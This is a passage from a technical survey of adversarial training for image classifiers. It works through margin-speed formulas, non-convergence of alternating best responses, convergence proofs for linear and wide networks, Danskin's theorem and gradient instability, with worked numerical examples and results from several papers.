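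The ℓ∞ norm needs a separate proof because its gradient does not exist when several pixels tie for the largest change. Xu and colleagues show that at a nearest boundary point, the logit margin has zero slope for every pixel that has changed by less than the maximum. For each pixel at the maximum, the slope has the opposite sign to the change. These pixels all have to move together for the distance to change, which leads to the same formula, with the sum of the absolute slopes as the denominator.

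An update that only rescales the logits has a speed of zero, because the logit margin at x̂ stays at zero.

### A numerical check on a line

The points are again at +1 and −1, with labels +1 and −1. The score is 5x − 2, so the boundary is at 0.4 and the margins are 0.6 and 1.4. Under an attack with a budget of 0.8, the signed scores are −1 and 3, and the average cross-entropy is 0.68.

Suppose a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes only the constant in the score. The factor 1 − p is 0.731 for the nearer point and 0.047 for the farther one. The constant rises by half their difference, 0.342, from −2 to −1.658.

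The numerator in the speed formula is +0.342 for the point at +1 and −0.342 for the point at −1, because the same change raises one signed score and lowers the other. The slope is 5 for both, so the formula gives margin changes of +0.068 and −0.068. These match the boundary's actual move from 0.4 to about 0.33. The average worst-case loss falls to 0.57.

The update was a good one even though it shrank one margin. The point at −1 is still 1.33 from the boundary, well beyond the budget, and the vulnerable point's margin has grown. A negative speed is therefore a clearer sign of trouble when the image's margin is already below the budget, and Xu and colleagues count these cases separately.

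### What happened to vulnerable images in one update

Xu and colleagues applied the formula to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 10-step PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 pixel units. They replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation because batch normalisation behaves differently in training and evaluation, which would have given the network two decision boundaries.

The experiment started from two partly trained networks. One was trained normally and had 85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The other was trained adversarially and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Each network took one step of adversarial training on a batch of training images, and the margin and speed were computed for the correctly classified images in that batch.

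The boundary moved towards 28.8% of the images with margins below 8 units in the ordinarily trained network, and towards 29.4% of such images in the adversarially trained one. The update used perturbed versions of these same images, so it reduced the margins of some of the images it was supposed to protect.

The other 70% or so gained margin. A random change to the weights would reduce about half the margins, because each direction of change is as likely as its opposite. The adversarial step therefore did much better than chance, but it failed to improve many of the vulnerable images.

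The two percentages show only which way the boundary moved relative to each image, not how far. An image whose distance to the boundary shrank by a thousandth of a unit counts the same as one whose distance shrank by half a unit. Xu and colleagues also rescaled the speeds in their plots so that the largest had a size of 1, so the plots show relative speeds but not changes in pixel units.

The measurements also depend on the FAB attack, which finds only locally nearest boundary points. Xu and colleagues ran FAB for 100 iterations and kept only boundary points that passed checks on their scores and gradients. About 85% of correctly classified images had such a point. The measured speed applies only to the part of the boundary near that point. If another part is closer, or becomes closer during the update, the true margin may change in the opposite direction.

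The formula also gives an instantaneous rate, but real training takes finite steps. A large step can bend the boundary so much that the initial rate is a poor estimate of the actual change. A region of another class can even appear or vanish near an image, and then the nearest boundary point no longer moves smoothly.

### Do the same images keep losing margin?

The two percentages come from one batch and one update for each network, so they do not establish that 29% of training images move steadily towards the boundary. A single update would look the same in two different cases. In the first, every vulnerable image has a 71% chance of gaining one small unit of margin in each update and a 29% chance of losing one. After 100 updates, an image would have gained about 42 units on average, and almost none would be closer to the boundary. In the second, the same 29% of images lose a unit every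 time, so after 100 updates they would be 100 units closer.

Xu and colleagues also followed a full run of adversarial training from scratch, again with a ResNet-18. At each iteration they computed the share of vulnerable images with negative speed. They left out the first ten epochs, when the network classified too few images correctly. The share decreased during training but never reached zero.

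This makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to one batch. It also counts against the idea that the conflict between images builds up until training breaks down, at least in this run. But we can't tell whether the same images lost margin repeatedly from only the share that lost margin at each iteration. That would require tracking individual images across many updates.

Part of the decrease may come from changes in which images are counted, rather than from better updates. The calculation includes only correctly classified images with margins below 8 units. Images leave this group when they become robust or misclassified, and newly correct images enter it with small margins.

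### How a lower average loss can reduce some margins

An optimiser lowers the average loss over a batch, so the loss on some images can rise. In the example on a line, the two points shared a single constant, so moving the boundary away from one moved it towards the other. A network with more weights may be able to increase both margins, but a gradient step can still reduce one of them.

Suppose two vulnerable images, A and B, have margins that depend on two shared weights, u and v:

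margin of A = 5 + u

margin of B = 3 − u + v.

Both weights start at zero, so the margins are 5 pixel units for A and 3 for B, both below the budget of 8. Suppose one extra unit of margin lowers the loss by 1 for A and by 3 for B. The drop is larger for B because cross-entropy often puts more emphasis on points nearer the boundary.

Raising u lowers the loss on A at a rate of 1 and raises the loss on B at a rate of 3, so gradient descent on the sum of the two losses lowers u. Raising v lowers the loss on B at a rate of 3 and doesn't affect A. With a step size of 0.1, u changes by −0.2 and v by +0.3. The margin of A falls to 4.8, and the margin of B rises to 3.5. To first order, the loss rises by 0.2 on A and falls by 1.5 on B, so the total falls by 1.3.

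A different step, raising u by 0.1 and v by 0.3, would have helped both images, giving them margins of 5.1 and 3.2. Gradient descent does not take that step because it would lower the total loss by only 0.7. It follows the steepest direction instead, which reduces one image's margin even though the network is flexible enough to protect both.

The weights on the images determine which one loses margin. If the loss fell by 3 per unit of margin for A and by 1 for B, the same calculation would give margins of 5.2 for A and 2.9 for B, so the image that was already nearer to the boundary would lose margin.

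Any loss that sums contributions from images through shared weights, not just cross-entropy, can reduce one image's margin while increasing another's. Cross-entropy weights each perturbed point by the factor 1 − p, so badly misclassified points count most. An image just inside the budget can therefore lose margin in an update driven mainly by an image far on the wrong side of the boundary.

The same trade-off appears in the speed formula for a full network. The weight change θ′ is minus the average of the loss gradients over the batch, so the speed for one image is a sum of contributions from every image in the batch. Images that depend on similar features may increase each other's margins, while images with opposing gradients may reduce them. Even an image's own contribution can be negative, because the update uses the gradient at its perturbed point, while its margin depends on the gradient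 at its nearest boundary point, which is generally a different input.

Xu and colleagues responded to the conflict with a training method that gives priority to small margins.

### Two groups of perturbed points

The distances so far were measured on clean images. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, studied perturbed images and measured scores rather than distances. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training for 200 epochs, then perturbed all 50,000 training images and plotted a histogram of the logit margins.

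The histogram had two peaks. One group of perturbed points had a large logit margin, so the network still scored the true class well above the others. In the other group, the leading scores were close together. Kanai and colleagues call the first group easy and the second difficult, and they take the difficult points to be near the decision boundary. They use this split to explain why some methods that reweight training images do badly under AutoAttack.

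They contrast this histogram with one for ordinary training, which did not have the same two peaks. But the histogram for ordinary training used clean images, while the one for adversarial training used perturbed images, so the second peak may not be due to adversarial training alone.

The split also varies with the data and the stage of training. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, the histogram had two peaks after 100 epochs but only one after 200. A fixed division of the training set into easy and hard images would not explain this change.

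### Small logit margins and small input margins

Kanai and colleagues support their reading with a bound that connects scores to distances. Suppose the logit of class k can change by at most L_k for each unit of ℓ∞ distance. The number L_k is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the function's steepness. For a rival class to catch up with the true class y, the perturbation must close the gap between their logits, so

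input margin ≥ logit margin / (L_y + L_max),

where L_max is the largest of the constants. If the right-hand side is at least ε, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction to a class with a strictly higher score.

The bound guarantees a large input margin when the logit margin is large and the logits are not too steep. When the logit margin is small, the guarantee is weak, but the point can still be far from the boundary.

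Suppose the logit margin of one image is 0.5 and falls by 0.05 for each pixel unit in the worst direction. If that slope stays constant, the boundary is 10 units away. Another image has a logit margin of 4 that falls by 1 for each unit, so its boundary is 4 units away. With a perturbation budget of 8 units, the image with the smaller logit margin is robust and the other is not.

Lipschitz constants are hard to compute for deep networks, so Kanai and colleagues use the size of each logit's gradient at the data point instead. This size can be smaller than the true constant, because the logit may be steeper elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Their estimate can therefore miss some images for which the original bound gives no guarantee.

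The sign of the logit margin at a perturbed point is more informative about distance than the margin's size. If the network classifies the clean image correctly but the perturbed version has a negative logit margin, the attack has crossed the boundary within the budget, so the clean image's input margin is below ε, whatever the scale of the logits. A positive sign means only that this attack did not cross the boundary.

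### Which of the three claims fits the measurements

The measurements contradict the claim that adversarial training brings clean points closer to the boundary, on average, than ordinary training does. The evidence is strongest for correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, where the gap between the two kinds of network was large. The slight decline in distance during the Fashion-MNIST run supports the claim only weakly, because the images stayed much farther from the boundary than under ordinary training.

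The claim about perturbed points has more indirect support. In the linear case, the attack moves every point towards the boundary, and the CIFAR-10 histogram shows a large group of perturbed training points with small logit margins. However, the histogram also shows a group with large margins, and none of these studies measured the perturbed points' distance from the boundary in input space. The claim is plausible for many perturbed points but too strong if applied to all of them.

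Direct measurements support the claim that, during individual updates, some clean points move closer to the boundary while others move away. In the one full run that Xu and colleagues followed, this opposing movement persisted but became less common. The measurements do not establish that particular images keep moving towards the boundary, or that their movement makes training unstable.

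## Can adversarial training cycle instead of converging?

Balcan and colleagues prove that adversarial training can keep changing a linear classifier forever when the trainer fully re-optimises it after every attack. They use a hinge loss with a penalty on large weights, so cycling does not require cross-entropy. Ordinary adversarial training takes only one gradient step on the weights per attack and behaves much better on the same problems.

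### The game between attacker and model

Balcan and colleagues treat adversarial training as a zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses a perturbation for every data point and the model chooses its weights. They alternate best responses, with the attacker maximising the loss for the latest weights and the model then minimising the loss on the perturbed points.

As before, feature i has mean μ_i in class +1 and −μ_i in class −1, and it is non-robust if |μ_i| is at most the ℓ∞ budget ε. The features are independent of each other once the label is known. The classifier has no bias term, and the model minimises

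average of max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

As with any linear classifier, the worst perturbation, −yε sign(w), shifts every example in a class by the same vector. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight and a positive mean μ_i in class +1, the attack moves that mean to μ_i − ε, which is zero or negative, and moves the feature's mean in class −1 to zero or above. On average, the feature then no longer favours the right class and usually favours the wrong one.

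### Why the weight cannot keep its sign

The model's next weight on that feature must be zero or negative. To prove this, suppose the best response to the attack still had w_i > 0. Split the signed score of a perturbed point into A, the part from all other features, and B, the part from feature i. B now averages at most zero within each class.

The hinge loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing B with its average cannot raise the expected loss. Independence allows this replacement without changing A. The hinge loss also never rises with the signed score, so replacing an average of zero or less with exactly zero cannot raise it either:

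E[max(0, 1 − A − B)] ≥ E[max(0, 1 − A − E[B | y])] ≥ E[max(0, 1 − A)].

The last expression is the loss with w_i = 0. Dropping the feature therefore does not increase the hinge loss, and it lowers the penalty, so a positive w_i was not a best response. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a negative weight must become zero or positive.

The proof relies only on the hinge loss being convex and never increasing as the signed score increases. Two-class cross-entropy has both properties, so the result also holds for cross-entropy with the same penalty.

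The new weight can be exactly zero, for example if the other features already give every perturbed point a signed score of at least 1. The attack formula then leaves that feature unperturbed. In the next round, the model trains on the feature with its clean means and can start using it again.

### When the weights never settle

Sign changes would not prevent convergence if the weights on non-robust features shrank towards zero. Balcan and colleagues therefore look for data on which these weights stay large enough to matter. One feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other features are non-robust, with positive means μ_j below ε/2, and the two labels are equally common. Let m be the Euclidean length of the list of these means, and let σ, taken to be at least 1, bound every feature's standard deviation. The weights never converge if

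p < 1 − ½(σ/m + λ/(2m²)) − σ/√(2λ).

The condition holds only when there are many non-robust features, which make m large, and the penalty is strong. With p = 0.7, σ = 1, λ = 20 and means of 0.1, it requires about 6,400 non-robust features.

Under this condition, the length of the weight vector stays above a fixed positive number, and the non-robust weights account for at least a fixed share of its squared length. Every non-robust weight reaches or crosses zero in each round, so it moves by at least its own size. The change from one round to the next therefore can't shrink to zero, as it would have to if the weights converged.

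In the example with 6,400 features and a budget of 0.25, the guaranteed share is only about 0.07% of the squared length. So although the theorem rules out convergence, the swings it guarantees may be small.

### The equilibrium that alternating moves miss

The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on non-robust features. The attacker can keep the model at this classifier by moving each non-robust feature just far enough to bring both class means to zero. Putting weight on the feature then wouldn't lower the model's loss, and moving it wouldn't raise the loss while its weight is zero.

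Adversarial training does not produce this attack. At the equilibrium weights, the formula −yε sign(w) does not perturb the unused features, because their weights are zero. The model then trains on these features with their clean means and gives them weight again, which restarts the cycle.

The equilibrium classifier is robust only in the sense that it ignores features whose class means the attacker can reverse. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing means can mislead. Two distributions with means 2.1ε apart may almost coincide after an attack, and two with the same mean may have shapes that no allowed perturbation can match.

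For a linear classifier there is a way round the alternation. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss leaves an ordinary minimisation:

average of max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Balcan and colleagues call minimising this objective optimal adversarial training, and prove that its solution also has zero weight on every non-robust feature.

### One gradient step or many

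The first experiment used artificial data with one robust feature that was right 70% of the time and 2,000 non-robust features with means of 0.01. The perturbation budget was 0.02. Under alternating training, the weights kept fluctuating. The classifier reached 100% clean accuracy by relying on the non-robust features, but its robust accuracy was always zero. Optimal adversarial training was more stable and reached 70% on both measures, as expected from a classifier that uses only the robust feature.

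The non-convergence theorem doesn't cover this experiment. With the penalty of λ = 0.01 that Balcan and colleagues used, the right-hand side of the condition is negative, so no probability p satisfies it. The condition is sufficient for non-convergence but not necessary, and the experiment suggests that the weights can fail to settle even when the condition is far from being met.

The second experiment trained a linear classifier to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST. Each round computed a new attack and then took five gradient steps on the weights. At an attack budget of 64/255, the weights changed almost three times as much between rounds under alternating training as under optimal adversarial training. By round 10, robust accuracy was around 20% for alternating training and 80% for optimal adversarial training. At 96/255, the figures were 0% and around 50%. At 128/255, where the attack can turn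 every image into the same grey, both methods had 0% robust accuracy.

The two methods had similar robust accuracy with one gradient step per round instead of five. A second step cut the accuracy of alternating training by 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. The formulas explain this result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. When training holds the perturbation fixed, the attack contributes ε sign(w_i) to the gradient for weight i wherever the hinge loss is active. That is also the derivative of the ε|w_i| term in the other objective, so the first step is the same for both methods unless a weight is exactly zero. From the second step on, alternating training uses perturbations computed for weights it has already changed.

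The usual procedure of Mądry and colleagues takes one weight step per attack, which is the version that did not suffer in this test.

### The same cycle with cross-entropy

The one-dimensional example with points at +0.5 and −0.5 and a budget of 0.8 cycles under cross-entropy too. When w is positive, the attack moves the points past each other, to −0.3 and +0.3, and the best response is a negative w. When w is negative, the attack pushes the points outwards to +1.3 and −1.3, and the best response is a positive w.

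Without a penalty these best responses are infinite, because the loss on two separated points keeps falling as w grows in the right direction. A penalty of 0.05w² makes them finite, and w alternates between 1.54 and −1.23. The worst-case cross-entropy at these weights is 0.95 and 1.78 respectively, well above the minimum of 0.69 at w = 0. Clean accuracy alternates between 100% and 0%, and robust accuracy is zero throughout.

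Gradient descent without the penalty, with a new attack before every step, oscillates much less. The slope of the worst-case loss is about 0.15 just above zero and about −0.65 just below it. With a step size of 0.1, a small positive w falls by about 0.015 per step until it crosses zero, and the next step raises it by about 0.065. Starting at 0.05, w goes to 0.035, 0.020, 0.005 and −0.010, then jumps to 0.055. It keeps moving between roughly −0.015 and 0.065.

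In this band, the worst-case loss stays within about 0.01 of its minimum. But about one step in five leaves w negative, which misclassifies both clean points. Clean accuracy can therefore swing widely while the loss curve stays nearly flat, if the scores are close to zero.

Reusing an attack for several gradient steps widens the band of values that w moves through. With five steps per attack, as in the MNIST experiment, w can range from about −0.075 to 0.30. Training the model to convergence on each attack produces the full alternation between best responses.

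Smaller steps narrow the band. For a step size η, the band runs from about −0.15η to 0.65η, so w converges to zero as the step size decreases towards zero. With a step size of 0.1/√t at step t, the band is about 0.0008 wide after 10,000 steps. But if the step size decreases too quickly, w takes too long to reach zero. Starting from w = 1, w reaches zero in about 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1/√t, but would need more than 10²⁶ steps with 0.1/t.

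Convergence does not make training useful here, because no weight makes either point robust.

### A cycle without overlapping classes

Training can cycle even when the perturbed classes don't overlap, if the model fully optimises its weights in each round. Suppose three features have the values (1, 0.3, 0.3) in class +1 and the opposite values in class −1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. The first feature alone gives a margin of 1, twice the budget, so the perturbed classes never overlap.

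With a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the best-response weights point in the same direction as the perturbed example of class +1. Initial training on clean data gives all three features positive weights. The attack then moves the example to (0.5, −0.2, −0.2), and the new weights point in that direction. The next attack moves the example to (0.5, 0.8, 0.8), and the weights change to match. The attack after that moves it back to (0.5, −0.2, −0.2). The model alternates between these two directions forever, and the attack fools it on both points each time.

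Gradient descent on cross-entropy solves the same problem. Starting from weights of (0.5, 0.8, 0.8), with a step size of 0.1 and a new attack before each step, it makes both points robust after five steps. After about 120 steps, the last two weights are near zero and the first has grown to about 2.5. The last two still jump back and forth across zero, but the jumps get smaller because the factor 1 − p shrinks as the first weight grows.

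Keeping old perturbed points would also break this cycle. The maximum-margin classifier for all versions of the example uses only the first feature. But Charles and colleagues show that keeping old points can help very little in the worst case if the learner may choose any linear classifier that separates all the points so far.

For two points at distance γ on opposite sides of the origin in d dimensions, and any target margin r up to the budget ε, the learner can keep its margin at r or below for

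½ exp( c(d − 1)r² / (γ + r)² )

rounds, where c is an unspecified constant. The proof uses spherical codes, sets of directions that all differ by at least some fixed angle. High-dimensional space has room for exponentially many, and perturbed points computed against one direction can leave the others available. This learner does not cycle, since each attack rules out the classifier it was aimed at, but its progress can be exponentially slow. The result requires the worst possible choice of classifier in every round. A learner that always took the maximum-margin classifier would succeed at once on these two points.

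### How fast gradient steps converge on separable data

Charles and colleagues then replace the arbitrary learner with gradient descent on the logistic loss. They assume that the data are linearly separable with ℓ2 margin γ, that ε is below γ, and that no input is longer than 1. Training starts from zero weights with a first step size of 1, and every later step size is at most

1 / (2ε/(γ − ε) + (1 + ε)²).

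After t steps the average worst-case loss is at most

1/t + [1/4 + (ln t)²/(γ − ε)²] / (η₁ + … + η_(t−1)),

where η_j is the size of step j. At a constant step size the loss therefore falls at a rate of (ln t)²/t. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the largest allowed step size is about 0.235, and the bound is 0.14 after 10,000 steps and 0.003 after a million.

For n points and any q above 1, a number of steps that grows no faster than (n/(γ − ε)²)^q is enough to guarantee every clean point a margin of at least ε. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random point per step, has the same (ln t)²/t rate with high probability when the weights are averaged over all steps so far.

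Ordinary gradient descent on clean points can be much slower. Charles and colleagues give an example with a single point at (1, 0) and starting weights (0, c), where the margin stays below ε for at least exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps. With c = 10 and ε = 0.5, that is about 485 million steps.

The (ln t)²/t rate is faster than the 1/√t rate that theory usually guarantees for convex losses with kinks. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₂ from every signed score, and this term has a kink only at w = 0. On separable data, gradient descent moves away from that point early on. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁, which has a kink wherever any single weight is zero. In the game of Balcan and colleagues, the weights on non-robust features should end up exactly zero, so the proof of the faster rate does not apply to that game.

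Charles and colleagues checked their results on artificial points in the plane and on two species from the Iris data set, a small table of flower measurements. On both, adversarial gradient descent quickly raised the margin to ε, then increased it much more slowly. On Iris, the margin followed the same pattern under stochastic gradient descent, but with more noise. They had expected this noise because a step that uses one point can reduce the margin of others.

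### Convergence in very wide networks

These proofs do not apply to deep networks, because their worst-case loss is not convex in the weights. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by making the network extremely wide. Each weight then needs to change only slightly during training, and the network's output is almost a linear function of the weights for such small changes.

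Adversarial training can be analyzed as online learning, in which a learner faces a new loss function every round, possibly chosen by an opponent. Here the opponent is the attack. If the losses are convex, gradient steps guarantee that the learner's average loss is not much worse than that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. Near its initial weights, a wide network's loss is close enough to convex for a similar guarantee.

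Their main theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, and its assumptions are:

- After each step, training projects the weights back into a small region around their starting values.
- The loss is convex and smooth in the network's output, with a bounded slope. Cross-entropy qualifies.
- The allowed perturbations of points from different classes do not overlap.
- The width is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, where R sets the size of the region, H is the number of layers and τ is the tolerated gap from the best possible loss.

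Reducing the tolerance τ to a tenth of its value requires ten million times the width. Under these assumptions, training visits at least one set of weights whose loss under the training attack is within τ of the lowest worst-case loss in the region. The attack can be any method, even an imperfect one, but the guarantee covers only that method.

The lowest loss in the region may be high. Gao and colleagues prove that the region contains a robust two-layer network, but the required width grows exponentially with the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduces the required width to a polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks and drops the projection step. The result requires every pair of training points to be well separated relative to the budget, and the exponent in the polynomial grows as the separation shrinks. The proof also uses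 a regression loss that is zero when the output equals the label, which is not true of cross-entropy.

Neither theorem guarantees that the weights converge or that the last network is good. Zhang and colleagues do bound the average loss over all steps, so bad networks can't make up most of the run. The one-dimensional example also has a low average loss, since it stays within 0.01 of the minimum while w keeps changing sign.

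### When several perturbations are equally bad

Danskin's theorem describes when the gradient at a single perturbed point can stand in for the gradient of the worst-case loss. Let g(w, δ) be the loss with weights w and perturbation δ, and let f(w) be its maximum over all allowed δ. If g is continuous and has a continuous gradient in w, the rate at which f changes in a direction v is

D_v f(w) = max over worst-case δ of v · ∇_w g(w, δ).

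If only one perturbation maximizes the loss, the worst-case loss f has a gradient, which is the gradient of g at that perturbation. A small enough step against this gradient lowers f. If several perturbations tie for the maximum, a step lowers f only if it lowers the loss at all of them.

Mądry and colleagues took the theorem to mean that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at any exact maximiser gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves this with a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an exact worst-case perturbation increases the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

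Volkan Cevher, who co-wrote that paper and the one by Robey and colleagues, gives a minimal example in lecture slides. The loss is wδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0, every δ maximises the loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and any step against it raises |w|. No other direction would have helped, because |w| is already at its minimum.

The problem can also occur when some direction would lower the loss on every perturbation. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations of an image tie for the highest loss, with loss gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). To first order, a gradient descent step on the first loss with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that loss by 1.0 but raises the second by 0.2, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.2. Mixing the gradients in proportions of one to three gives (0, 1), and a step against that with the same learning rate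 lowers both losses by 0.1.

Latorre and colleagues build a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. It computes several adversarial examples and, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. But PGD still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, the usual choice, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

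It isn't clear how often exact ties occur in practice. Cevher's slides show that PGD runs from different starting points end at perturbations that are far apart but have similar, not necessarily equal, losses. A near-tie still matters when the learning rate is large, because one step can change which perturbation has the highest loss.

Training can also converge when some steps raise the worst-case loss. For a convex worst-case loss, the gradient at any exact maximiser is a subgradient, the slope of a line or plane that touches the loss and never rises above it. Individual subgradient steps can raise the loss, but if the step size decreases at a suitable rate, they still approach the minimum, as the weight did in the one-dimensional example. This requires an exact maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which a perturbation that is not a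 maximiser yields a gradient of zero, so training stops before reaching a minimum.

### Telling the causes apart

Overlapping classes, full optimisation against an old attack, and kinks in the worst-case loss can each keep the weights moving, and each calls for a different change. With points at ±0.5, lowering the budget from 0.8 to 0.4 removes the overlap. The attack then leaves both points on the correct side for any positive w, and neither best responses nor gradient steps change the sign of w. In the three-feature example, which has no overlap, computing a new attack before every gradient step ends the cycle. The remaining jumps come from the kinks and are proportional in size to the learning rate.

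Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already avoids the conditions for the largest cycles. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the perturbed classes rarely overlap, and each attack is used for only one weight update. Overlap on individual features may still be common. The loss also still has kinks, and a fixed learning rate can keep the weights jumping across them. If kinks were the main cause of unstable training, lowering the learning rate should shrink the fluctuations roughly in proportion.

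## What makes gradients unstable in deep networks?

In a deep network, a small change to the weights can move the worst perturbation of an image to a different part of the allowed region. The gradient at the new perturbed point may differ sharply from the gradient at the old one.

### How far the gradient can jump

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), bound the size of this jump. They assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most L_θθ per unit of change in the weights, and by at most L_θx per unit of change in the input. If G(θ) is the gradient of the worst-case loss at weights θ, then

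‖G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx.

The first term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights get closer. The second does not, because the two worst perturbed points can lie on opposite sides of the clean point, 2ε apart, even when the weights are nearly identical. The worst-case loss stays continuous, but its slope can jump.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ, a clean input of 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker adds ε to the input when θ is positive and subtracts it when θ is negative. The slope of the worst-case loss is therefore (1 − ε)/2 when θ is just below zero and (1 + ε)/2 when it is just above, a jump of ε. The slope goes from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε is 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 when ε is 1.2, so in the second case the worst-case loss has its minimum at θ = 0. In the earlier example with points at ±0.5, the slope also jumps by ε, which is 0.8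 there.

The bound limits how large a jump can be, not how often jumps occur. It holds for any sufficiently smooth loss and does not depend on the distance to the decision boundary. ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption because they have kinks of their own, but according to Liu and colleagues, the possible size of a jump still grows with ε.

### Small gradients early, large gradients late

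Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 pixel units. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller over the first 2,000 weight updates, the weights moved less from their starting values, and the robust error on the training images fell more slowly. In the worst case, every unit in one layer outputs zero for every training image. No gradient then reaches the layers before it, and the network gives the same answer to every input. This usually happens in narrow networks with large budgets.

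Over the last 2,000 updates the order was reversed. The gradient was almost zero after ordinary training and increased with the budget. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained networks were still oscillating at the end of training. Kinks could explain the large gradients, since the slope of |w| is 1 or −1 however close w is to zero, but so could poor fit. The gradients were measured on single batches, and cross-entropy gives every point a weight of 1 − p. If many points remain poorly fitted, batch gradients stay large even at a smooth minimum, where they cancel only when averaged over the whole training set.

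Liu and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a second experiment. They moved the trained weights a short distance in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at each end. Along a random direction, the perturbations were very similar and the robust error did not change. Along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, the perturbations were much less alike and the robust error rose steeply. The curvature in the sharpest directions also increased with the budget. Abrupt changes in the attack therefore accompany sharp curvature, but the experiment can't show which causes the other. A step that greatly changes a network's predictions will probably change its input gradients as well.

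If large budgets stall early learning, starting with a small one should help. Liu and colleagues increased the budget ε from zero to its target, either linearly or along a cosine curve, and then held it constant. On MNIST with a target budget of 0.4, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget and prevented divergence at high rates. Warming up the learning rate instead did not bring similar benefits.

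The effect on final robustness was smaller. The table compares a constant budget with the linear schedule under a 100-step Auto-PGD attack on cross-entropy. The CIFAR-10 networks used a training budget of 8/255.

| Network | Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | constant | 98.4% | 84.8% |
| LeNet, MNIST | linear | 98.9% | 86.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | constant | 71.8% | 41.8% |
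| VGG, CIFAR-10 | linear | 76.4% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | constant | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | linear | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| Three ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | constant | 79.0% | 49.7% |
| Three ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | linear | 79.7% | 50.3% |

For the last two rows, Liu and colleagues restarted the learning rate twice during training, saved a network at the end of each period and combined the three networks' predictions. This raised robust accuracy by seven points with a constant budget, and scheduling the budget added only about half a point more. The gain on MNIST was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. A gentle start seems to matter more for whether training works at all than for the network's final robustness.

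### Training on random labels

Random labels are a harder test of whether training can converge. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with labels drawn uniformly at random from the ten classes, so a network could fit the data only by memorising each image. They trained a WideResNet on this data using 10-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8 pixel units.

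With true labels, plain adversarial training and TRADES both reached almost 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With random labels, plain adversarial training failed to converge, while TRADES reached 99.8% accuracy on clean training images and 99.6% under PGD. Dong and colleagues found the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures and with ℓ2 perturbations, although TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN.

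The network was therefore large enough to fit the perturbed points, but plain adversarial training failed to find weights that did so. PGD can overstate robustness, but the TRADES network's accuracy fell from 9.8% on clean test images to 0.15% under PGD, so the attack still had usable gradients on those images.

To explain the difference, Dong and colleagues took short steps from the initial weights in a random direction, recomputed the attack after each step and measured how much the gradient had changed. The gradient changed abruptly even after very small steps for plain adversarial training, but more smoothly for TRADES and for ordinary cross-entropy on clean images. During plain adversarial training, gradients on the same images also agreed less from one epoch to the next. This second result is harder to interpret, because failing to learn may itself make a run's gradients erratic.

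The loss of plain adversarial training equals the clean cross-entropy plus the extra loss that the attack causes. Over the first 1,000 updates, the gradient of this extra loss was larger relative to the clean gradient than that of the TRADES penalty. TRADES therefore begins much like ordinary training. Clean accuracy started to rise during the first 25 epochs, while robust accuracy did not. The gradient of the penalty later became larger than the clean gradient.

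Dong and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy on perturbed points alone gives unstable, high-variance gradients, whereas TRADES memorises the clean images first and then their perturbed versions. They prove a bound like that of Liu and colleagues, in which the gradient of the worst-case loss can change by up to 2εK more than the clean gradient does. K is the gradient's maximum change per unit change in the input. A similar argument for TRADES gives 2βεK′, where β is the weight on the penalty and K′ is a different constant. Nobody knows how K and K′ compare, so the conclusion about which method is more stable rests on the measurements rather than on these bounds.

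### Do the controls isolate the loss?

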